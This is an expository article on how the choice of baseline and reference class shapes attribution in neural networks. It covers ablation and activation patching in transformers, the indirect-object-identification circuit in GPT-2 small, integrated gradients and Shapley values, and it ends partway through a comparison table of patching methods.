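# Baselines and reference classes in attributing neural network behaviour to components

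## What it means to attribute a behaviour to a component

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Much of the work consists of attribution, which means assigning responsibility for a behaviour, usually with a number, to something that helped produce it. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attributions by whether the credit goes to a part of the input, an example in the training data, or a component inside the network. An example of a component attribution is the claim that one small part of a language model is responsible for the model's ability to name the right person at the end of a sentence.

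Attributing a behaviour to a component means comparing the network as it ran with the network as it would have run otherwise. The network could have run differently in many ways, and how much credit the component gets depends on which alternative the researcher picks. A baseline is the input or activation value used in the alternative run. A reference class is the group of inputs or trained models that the attribution covers.

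### The parts of a transformer

Most current work on component attribution concerns the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants. A transformer language model takes in a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the token that comes next. It first turns every token into a vector, the embedding. From there on each position in the text has a residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as simply the sum of the original embedding and the output of all previous layers. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

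$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and each layer $k$ contributes one attention output and one MLP output. The equation omits layer normalisation, which in models such as GPT-2 rescales what each layer reads from the stream, and rescales the stream once more before the model turns it into predictions. The sum itself still holds exactly, but how much one contribution counts in the prediction depends on the size of the whole stream.

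The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads that work in parallel. A head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of the information at those positions, and adds the result to the current position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It projects the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and projects the result back. The entries in the larger space are the block's neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

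A component is any internal part that a researcher can change separately, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a neuron, and its activation is the value it computes on a given input. Isolating one component takes some care. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural coding mistake, which is to set channels to zero in the output of the whole attention layer. The layer's output matrix has already mixed the heads together by then, so the change does not isolate any one of them. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a procedure that avoids this by putting a separate on-off gate on each head's contribution before it enters the residual stream.

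These may also not be the right parts to study. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may span several layers. Heads and blocks are convenient units because the architecture already separates them, but the network's computation may not divide most naturally into those units.

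### A behaviour and a number for it

The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it in a study of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the right answer is a single token, which is easy to score.

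An attribution needs a metric, a single number that represents the behaviour. For IOI, the usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and GPT-2 small's mean logit difference across 100,000 of them was 3.56. Because softmax is exponential, a difference of that size on a single prompt makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of the prompts. The right name's mean probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to the rest of the vocabulary.

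Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives when metrics disagree. It cancels out the effect of any component that raises the logits of both candidate names equally, such as one that only signals that a name should come next. It is also close to linear in the residual stream. Probability is not linear, so adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is cruder still because it ignores any change too small to alter which answer ranks first. However, the logit difference rises just as much when the wrong name's logit falls as when the right name's logit rises, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that varying the metric, or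 the way of altering the prompt, could lead to different interpretability results.

Linearity allows a quick first estimate of what each head does. If $d$ is the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John", then the dot product of $d$ with a head's output at the final position is the amount that the head adds directly to the logit difference, before normalisation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by how this quantity changes between conditions, but does not assume that the scores add up to the effect of changing the heads, because normalisation and later layers can respond nonlinearly. A researcher has to intervene on the heads to measure that effect.

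### Ablation, patching and circuits

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. The simplest such value is zero. Another is the component's mean activation over a set of inputs called the reference distribution. If the logit difference falls after the replacement, the component was supporting the right answer, at least relative to that value.

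Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another, chosen input. On IOI, the researcher first runs the model on a counterfactual input (many papers call it the corrupted input), such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the original prompt, overwrites one head's activation with the saved one, and measures the logit difference. The two prompts differ only in who gives the drink, so a head that responds only to the grammar will have much the same activation on both, and patching it will change little. Patching therefore finds the components that process the difference between the two prompts and misses those that do the same thing on both.

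We can also copy activations from the original run into the counterfactual one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this "denoising", and they call the procedure above "noising". Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two can identify different components.

Papers use the terms "ablation" and "patching" inconsistently. Barez and colleagues use "activation patching" for any replacement, including zeros and means, while Heimersheim and Nanda list "resample ablation" as another name for patching. Readers therefore have to check what each experiment put in the component's place.

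A circuit is a subset of components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed one for IOI with 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by ablating the attention heads outside it. The mean logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. Researchers call this property faithfulness.

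That 87% already depends on a baseline. Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of each head outside the circuit with its mean over sentences that had the same templates but three unrelated names. They did not use the mean over the IOI prompts themselves because every IOI prompt repeats a name, so that mean would have preserved information about the repetition, which the ablation was supposed to remove.

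### The effect formula and its four open choices

Barez and colleagues put ablation and patching into one formula. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, let $M$ be the metric, and let $S$ be a component or a set of components. The effect of $S$ on $x$ is

$$s(S,x) = M(f(x)) - M\left(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\right)$$

where the second term comes from a run on the same input with the activations of $S$ set to the replacement value $\tilde h_S$. If the logit difference on a prompt is 3.5, and 2.5 after the replacement, the effect is 1. For a behaviour as a whole, represented by a distribution $B$ of prompts, the effect is the average

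$$s(S,B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\left[s(S,x)\right].$$

The formula yields a number only after the researcher has also specified the replacement value, the inputs, the state of the other components, and the trained network that $f$ refers to.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component's activation, even though replacing the activation with zero seems to remove the component. Later layers developed alongside a component that usually produced something. Wang and colleagues, who got noisy results from zero ablation, suspected that these layers may rely on the component's average output as a hidden constant. Researchers also use means, activations from other prompts and several other replacements, and each makes a different comparison.

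The inputs matter because both terms of the formula depend on $x$. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to their prompts that repeated the correct name ("Mary had a good day"). The mean logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit in 23.4% of cases. The heads that normally steer attention away from the repeated name now attended to both names. An effect averaged over the original templates therefore has to be measured again on these prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out more generally that patching results are not evidence about behaviour outside the prompt distribution used to obtain them.

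Definitions of activation patching differ on what happens to the other components. In Barez and colleagues' definition, the remaining computation proceeds normally after the replacement, so later layers respond to the altered residual stream. *HydraHead* (2026) defines it with all other components kept at their values from the original run. Taken literally, these are two different experiments. Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later head that uses its output adds another 1. Replacing the first head's output with zero lowers the logit difference by 3 if the later head can respond, but by 2 if the researcher freezes the later head. If the later head instead compensated for the loss, as some do, the first definition would give the smaller number. Even when all later components can respond, the result describes a replacement inside an otherwise intact model. *Causal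 Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* cautions that such a result does not prove that the chosen heads could produce the behaviour by themselves.

Finally, $f$ is one particular trained network. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, they again found a few heads that directly influenced the logits, but not all of those heads attended to the two names. Two networks of the same size and design can also differ if they were trained with different random seeds, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. A claim about "the model" may concern one set of weights or every network that the same training recipe would produce, and evidence from one set of weights bears directly only on the narrower claim.

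### A worked example

The effect of the replacement value is easiest to see in a toy model. Suppose the output is $a + b$, the sum of two components, and the metric is the output itself. Component $a$ is 5 on every input. Component $b$ is 3 on English prompts and −1 on French prompts, and the two languages are equally common. The output is therefore 8 on English prompts and 4 on French prompts.

Since the components simply add, replacing $a$ with some value $r$ changes the output by $a - r$, and the same holds for $b$. The effect of a component is its own value minus the replacement value. The mean of $a$ is 5 and the mean of $b$ is 1, which gives the following effects on an English prompt:

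| Replacement | Effect of $a$ | Effect of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 − 0 = 5 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Mean over both languages | 5 − 5 = 0 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Activation from a French prompt | 5 − 5 = 0 | 3 − (−1) = 4 |

Under zero ablation, $a$ is more important than $b$. Under mean ablation and patching, $a$ has no effect and $b$ accounts for everything. The rows use the same model, prompt and metric, and differ only in the baseline. Zero ablation shows how much of the total of 8 each component supplies. Patching from a French prompt shows which component makes the English output differ from the French one, and $a$ contributes nothing to that difference because it never varies.

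Averaging over inputs also changes the measured effect. On a French prompt, the effect of $b$ is −1 under zero ablation, −2 under mean ablation, and −4 when its activation is replaced with one from an English prompt. Its average effect over both languages is therefore 1 under zero ablation and 0 under the other two methods. Although $b$ is the only component that distinguishes the languages, those two methods give it an average of zero because its positive and negative effects cancel. The IOI logit difference avoids much of this cancellation because its sign depends on which name is correct on each prompt.

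The example doesn't show why the other components matter, because the output is a sum and the effect of $b$ is the same whatever the value of $a$. If the output were instead the larger of the two values, the effect of $b$ would depend on $a$.

Papers do not always state the replacement value behind their attributions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that if removing a head degrades performance, the head must have contributed causally, though it adds that shifts away from the usual activation distribution can complicate the interpretation. Component $a$ passes this test easily when its output is replaced with zero but fails when its output is replaced with the average. The causal claim is defensible if it specifies the comparison. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether the head processes anything about the input or only supplies a constant that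 later layers depend on.

The disagreement also occurs in real networks. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) measured the importance of attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on IOI with several replacement values. They compared the resulting rankings with the one from counterfactual inputs, which replaced the names with random ones. The rank correlation was 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation, where 1 would mean an identical order. Ranking components by zeroing them would therefore give an order only moderately similar to the one obtained using counterfactual inputs.

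## Baselines when credit goes to input features

Researchers debated baselines for pixels and words before baselines for attention heads. The input case is easier to follow because a person can look at a baseline image and judge whether it is empty. Most of the debate concerned two methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, which researchers have since applied to components.

### Integrated gradients

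A natural way to score an input feature is by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a network with one input to show how this can fail. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

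Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline input $x'$ and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two. If $F$ is the network's output, feature $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

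This agreement holds in general. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

If the output at the baseline is close to zero, the attributions divide up $F(x)$ itself and a reader can mostly ignore the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore looked for neutral baselines and suggested a black image for image networks and an all-zero embedding for text. They compared using a baseline to how people assign blame, by imagining what would have happened without the cause.

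They also gave a mathematical argument for their method. Many paths lead from $x'$ to $x$, and each divides the credit differently. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features that play the same role in the network and have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, cautions that the uniqueness proofs all fix the class of attribution methods and the path in advance. The proofs also take the baseline as given, and completeness holds for any $x'$, so the axioms don't help in choosing it.

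The meaning of a zero baseline depends on the input's units. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), which extends the method to internal neurons, illustrates one of the axioms with a model converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The attributions stay the same if the input and baseline are converted too. If the modeller keeps 0 as the baseline, it moves from about −18°C to 0°C, and the attributions will usually change even though the predictions do not.

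### What a missing pixel looks like

With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the formula is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel gets no credit, however strongly the network responds to it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, ran integrated gradients on the image classifier Inception V4 and found that the attributions for a killer whale did not highlight the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour likewise gives no credit to pixels of that colour. They also describe a medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, but with a baseline of all zeros that reading gets no credit for the model's prediction of danger.

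This is correct in the sense that, if black stands for "missing", a black pixel should get no credit. But real objects can also be black. Sturmfels and colleagues went through several alternative baselines, each with its own assumption about what a missing pixel would have been.

| Baseline | Assumed value of a missing pixel | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | That colour | Pixels of that colour get no credit |
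| Valid image farthest from the input | As different as possible from the real value | Still contains a lot of information about the input |
| Blurred copy of the input | Similar to the neighbouring pixels | Favours fine detail over smooth areas |
| Uniform random noise | Any value, independent of the neighbours | Some pixels match the input by chance |
| Gaussian noise around the input | Something near the real value | Some pixels match the input by chance |
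| Images from the training data | Whatever real images have there | Needs many samples |

Averaging over many baselines reduces the chance matches. Expected gradients, which Sturmfels and colleagues credit to Erion and colleagues, draws the baseline from a distribution $D$ and takes the average:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

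The attributions now sum to $F(x)$ minus the mean output over the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives. $D$ is usually the training data.

This allows black pixels to get credit, but the credit still depends on a reference. If the network is linear and feature $i$ has weight $w_i$, integrated gradients gives the feature $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, and averaging over $D$ gives $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and its mean. A pixel of exactly average brightness gets no credit, for the same reason that the constant component $a$ in the earlier toy model had no effect under mean ablation. In a nonlinear network, the credits from different baselines may not cancel exactly.

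Sturmfels and colleagues warn against choosing a baseline because its picture looks sensible. They altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the correct label. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, produced a more convincing picture than expected gradients because it outlined the digit. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, and removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied on it. Their comparison of baselines did not identify a best one.

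### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply them to a prediction, we start with no feature values known, reveal the features one at a time, and record how much the prediction changes when each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, then

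$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

and the values sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The same formula can divide credit among components.

A network needs a value for every input, so something has to replace the features outside $S$. The simplest option is a single baseline, as in integrated gradients. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line between these points, where $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so $x_1$ gets all the credit. Shapley values are computed by changing one feature at a time and averaging over the possible orders. The output rises only when the second feature changes, so each feature gets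 1/2. They concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

More often, researchers average the prediction over a distribution of values for the missing features. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, compares three such distributions:

- The marginal version draws the missing features from their usual joint distribution and ignores the known ones.
- The conditional version draws them only from cases that share the known values.
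- The interventional version draws them from the values they would take if somebody set the known features by hand in the real world. Heskes and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, developed this one.

If the features are independent, all three agree. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a very small example in which the first two do not. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$ completely. Both features are binary, 0 and 1 are equally likely, and in the data the two features are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the average prediction depends on what is known:

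| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. If we know that $x_2 = 1$, we also know that $x_1 = 1$, so the conditional prediction is 1. The marginal version still draws $x_1$ as 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first raises the prediction by 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each feature gets 1/4. In the marginal version, only $x_1$ ever raises the prediction, so it gets 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0.

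The interventional version depends on why the features are equal. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the real world, setting $x_2$ by hand does not change $x_1$, and the result is the same as in the marginal version. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 also makes $x_1$ equal to 1, and each feature gets 1/4. The model, data and input are the same in both cases, and only the assumed direction of causation differs.

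### Explaining the model or the system it describes

Janzing and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to credit a feature that the model never uses. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers fed into the model. The features may influence one another in complicated ways, but the numbers are simply the causes of the model's output, and anyone can change one without changing the rest. Setting some inputs by hand therefore leaves the others at their usual joint distribution, and averaging the output over that distribution gives the causal effect. Conditioning on $x_2 = 1$, by contrast, also changes what we expect of $x_1$. If the model ignores $x_2$, any resulting change in the prediction comes from $x_1$.

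SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, had a theoretical justification based on conditional averages, but its creators approximated these with marginal averages, which were easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that marginal averages were the right quantity to use and that the attempted improvements made the attributions worse.

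Confusingly, they call the marginal version "interventional", by which they mean an intervention on the program's inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) uses the same term and finds a serious difficulty with each version. Conditional averages require a model of how the features depend on one another. Marginal averages require predictions for combinations of features that may never occur, and a network's output on such inputs may mean little.

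The example with two binary features has this problem too. To compute the marginal values, we need the model's prediction for (1, 0), an input that never appears in the data. A second model, $g = x_2$, agrees with $f = x_1$ on every input that can occur, but the marginal version gives all the credit to $x_1$ in $f$ and to $x_2$ in $g$. The conditional version gives 1/4 to each feature in both models. The marginal version is right to distinguish the models if we want to know what each program computes, but the difference never matters if we care only about real cases.

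Watson replies to both camps that each distribution suits a different question. An auditor who wants to know what a model has learned can use the marginal version, even if some of the inputs are unrealistic, such as teenage grandmothers. A doctor who wants to learn about a disease from a model of it needs one of the other two, because changing one thing about a patient changes others. The interventional version is best when causal knowledge is available, but that knowledge is seldom complete.

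Watson's experiments show that the choice matters on real data. In a model that predicts the progression of diabetes, total cholesterol received fairly large attributions in the marginal version and almost none in the other two, because it is strongly correlated with other cholesterol measurements. In a model of the risk scores that COMPAS, a commercial program, gave to defendants awaiting trial, race received more credit in the interventional version than in the marginal one. This is partly because Watson assumed that race influences the other features, and the marginal version captures only race's direct effect on the score.

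Watson also compared high-risk defendants with a narrower group than the whole dataset, namely defendants aged 33 or under who had at least one prior offence but scores in the lower half. With marginal values, the gap between the attributions to race for Black and white defendants was significantly larger against this group than against the whole dataset. The choice of comparison group can thus affect how much evidence of bias an audit finds.

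Watson's distinction settles much of the dispute, because the two sides were often measuring different things. But it doesn't remove the objection about impossible inputs. Anyone explaining the model still has to decide whether the explanation should cover its behaviour on inputs it will never receive. The same question arises when a researcher overwrites one activation inside a network and leaves the others unchanged.

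### Scoring one baseline with another

If no argument settles which baseline is best, an experiment might. The usual experiment is deletion, which ranks the pixels by attribution, replaces them one at a time starting with the highest-ranked, and measures how quickly the score for the correct class falls. A good ranking should make it fall fast. Insertion does the reverse, starting from an image made up only of replacement values and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first.

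Both tests need a replacement value, which is another baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues had already noticed that the blurred baseline did especially well when they deleted pixels by blurring them. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, explain this kind of result with a linear model. Replacing pixel $i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best possible ranking for deletion sorts the pixels by $w_i x_i$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero computes this same product. Gradient times input, occlusion (which covers up parts of the image) and RISE (which uses random masks) produce the same ranking, so they also get the best score.

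Different methods score best when random noise is added to the pixel, because the expected change in the output then depends on the weight $w_i$ but not on the pixel's value $x_i$. Picard and colleagues conclude that the best methods are saliency, which is the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Their proof seems to contain a sign error. The noise they define is never negative, so disturbing a pixel with a positive weight raises the output on average, and deletion would give the best score to a ranking from the smallest weight to the largest. Correcting the error doesn't change the point about baselines, since the best ranking still doesn't depend on the pixel's value.

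Picard and colleagues found a similar dependence beyond linear models, in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, and the methods' ranking by deletion score varied greatly with the replacement values. Their ranking by insertion score was much steadier. However, about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, because insertion begins with an image made only of replacement values. The insertion ranking may be stable mostly because it reflects which methods restore a recognisable image in the fewest steps.

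The replacements that removed the most information also tended to produce the least natural images. A realistic background looks more natural, but it can restore the information the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the background is deleted and a generative model fills it in, the model adds more snow. They propose searching for an image that produces almost no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This image looked very different for each of the nine models they tried, so an input with almost no information for one network can still contain a lot for another.

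### A system with known equations

The correct attribution for an image is unknown, so it is hard to tell whether an odd attribution comes from a bad baseline or a surprising network. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, therefore studied the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Its state moves around a butterfly-shaped figure with two lobes, and small differences near the centre decide which lobe it enters next. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to predict the state a short time ahead, and it reached an $R^2$ of 0.9999.

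Higgs and colleagues first ran integrated gradients with the average state as the baseline. The two lobes looked roughly alike, and the inputs had little importance near the centre. They then moved the baseline to the far edge of the left lobe and changed nothing else. Importance fell almost to zero for states near the new baseline and grew towards the centre and the right lobe, where the states are farthest from it. They consider both maps correct. Each map divides up the difference between the forecast for a given state and the forecast for the baseline, which is an average state in the first map and an extreme one in the second. An input can look important simply because its value is far from the baseline.

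Because the equations are known, they could also compute what each kind of attribution should be without using the network. Excluding one unusual method, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with references that used the same kind of baseline, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with references that used another kind. A method that is accurate for its own kind of baseline can therefore look poor when scored against another, much as in the deletion tests. The system has only three variables, so these figures do not show how large the effect would be in a big network.

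Higgs and colleagues also describe a climate example from Mamalakis and colleagues (2023), whose network estimates the average global temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a baseline of 0°C everywhere, the credit for a prediction of 15.4°C was spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, the land and the midlatitude oceans stood out. With a map for 2025 as the baseline, only 0.3°C warmer than the year being explained, the attributions were small. A climate scientist might reasonably want to use any of these three baselines.

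### What no choice of baseline can provide

Even when a researcher has chosen a suitable baseline and reported it, the attributions may not show what would happen if a feature changed a little. For example, the single-input models $F(x) = x$ and $G(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both output 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so any method that satisfies completeness gives $x$ an attribution of 1 in both models. But increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises the output of $F$ and lowers the output of $G$.

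In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near the input. A large positive attribution therefore does not, in general, guarantee that raising the feature will raise the output.

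This limitation doesn't make the attributions wrong as a division of $F(x) - F(x')$, and it doesn't apply to some restricted classes of models, such as linear models. In a linear model, if a feature is not at its baseline value, dividing its attribution by $x_i - x'_i$ gives its weight, which determines how the output responds to any change in that feature. For a neural network, a researcher who wants to know the effect of a particular change can make that change and run the model again.

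## What an activation is replaced with

Choosing a value to overwrite an activation is like choosing one to blank out a pixel, except that a researcher cannot look at the new activation and judge whether it seems empty. Let $A(x)$ be a component's activation on input $x$, and let $f(x_{[A \leftarrow r]})$ be the output when the researcher replaces that activation with $r$ and recomputes the later layers. Most experiments use one of six choices for $r$. In the table, $X'$ is a random input from the reference distribution, independent of $x$; $x'$ is a counterfactual input that the researcher wrote to match $x$; and $\varepsilon$ is random noise.

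| Replacement | Value of $r$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | What happens if its output is the average one, whatever the input? |
| Gaussian noise | $A(x) + \varepsilon$ | What happens if its output becomes less precise? |
| Resampled activation | $A(X')$ | What happens if it responds to an unrelated input? |
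| Matched counterfactual | $A(x')$ | How much of the difference between two prompts passes through it? |
| Optimal constant | $a^*$ | How well can the model do if the component carries no information about the input? |

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that setting a component's output to zero (zero ablation) is the same as deleting the component, and setting it to its mean (mean ablation) is the same as replacing the component with a constant vector. The paper uses this to cut GPT-2 small down to the parts needed for a single task, which removes up to 82.77% of the parameters.

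*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, writes a head's output as $A(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from it on input $x$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. A signal shared by every prompt in the reference distribution is part of $\mu$, so mean ablation does not remove it. This is why Wang and colleagues took their means over sentences without a repeated name.

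Even with the distribution fixed, an ablation requires further choices. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each token position. Their IOI prompts vary in length, and only the longest one reaches the final position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own activation. To avoid this, they pool all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards. In their zero ablation, they do not ablate the padding token at the start of every prompt, because its activation never depends on the input and heads may attend to it when no other token is relevant.

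A mean can be a vector that no input produces. Resampling avoids this, but a resampled activation carries information about the wrong input, so a name mover head would push the model towards a name from another sentence. In all of these cases $r$ is independent of $x$, which Li and Janson call total ablation. Gaussian noise is only a partial ablation because $A(x) + \varepsilon$ still contains $A(x)$. A matched counterfactual is also partial because the researcher wrote $x'$ to resemble $x$, and its activation can carry information about $x$.

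### What a matched prompt leaves out

If the metric responds roughly linearly to a component, patching from a matched prompt gives an effect of about

$$\left(A(x) - A(x')\right)\cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial A}.$$

When the two activations are equal, the effect is zero, no matter how much the output depends on the component. Component $a$ in the earlier toy model is the extreme case, because its activation never changes.

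Because attention heads in a transformer never read from later positions, the activations at every position before the first changed token are identical on both prompts, and patching them has no effect. In the IOI pair that differs only in who gives the drink, these positions include the whole first clause.

Ignoring what the prompts share is useful if we only want to know how the model chooses between two names, not how it knows to produce a name at all. But it means that the researcher's choice of counterfactual determines which parts of the computation can receive credit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, an interpretability benchmark, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If the counterfactual swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than simply producing the right name. They therefore fix a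 set of counterfactuals for every prompt so that methods can be compared on the same task.

The choice of replacement can greatly change which components patching identifies. In Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patching missed most of the three main name mover heads when they changed only the second occurrence of the repeated name. When they changed the two names in the first clause, almost every version of the method found all three. They attribute this to different token changes tracing different information. Changing the first two names while keeping their positions shows where the model processes the names themselves, which is what the name movers do.

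Matched prompts are also hard to write for some behaviours. Li and Janson note that the method works best when the two prompts share almost all their tokens, and that researchers have mostly used it on toy tasks where such pairs are easy to construct. It isn't obvious what the matched counterfactual would be for a behaviour as broad as writing politely.

### Noise and token replacement

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores facts. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, and then restored activations from the original run to see which ones brought back "Paris". Their results pointed to the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. One can instead replace the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum", so that the altered prompt is an ordinary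 sentence with its own answer.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts and restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with token replacement, whether they measured probability or logit difference. When they varied the number of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

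They then ran both methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, averaging over 500 prompts and changing only the second occurrence of the repeated name. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric, the methods detected different heads:

| Heads in the known circuit | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
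| Heads that detect the repeated name | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Heads that steer attention away from it | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers, which favour the wrong name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

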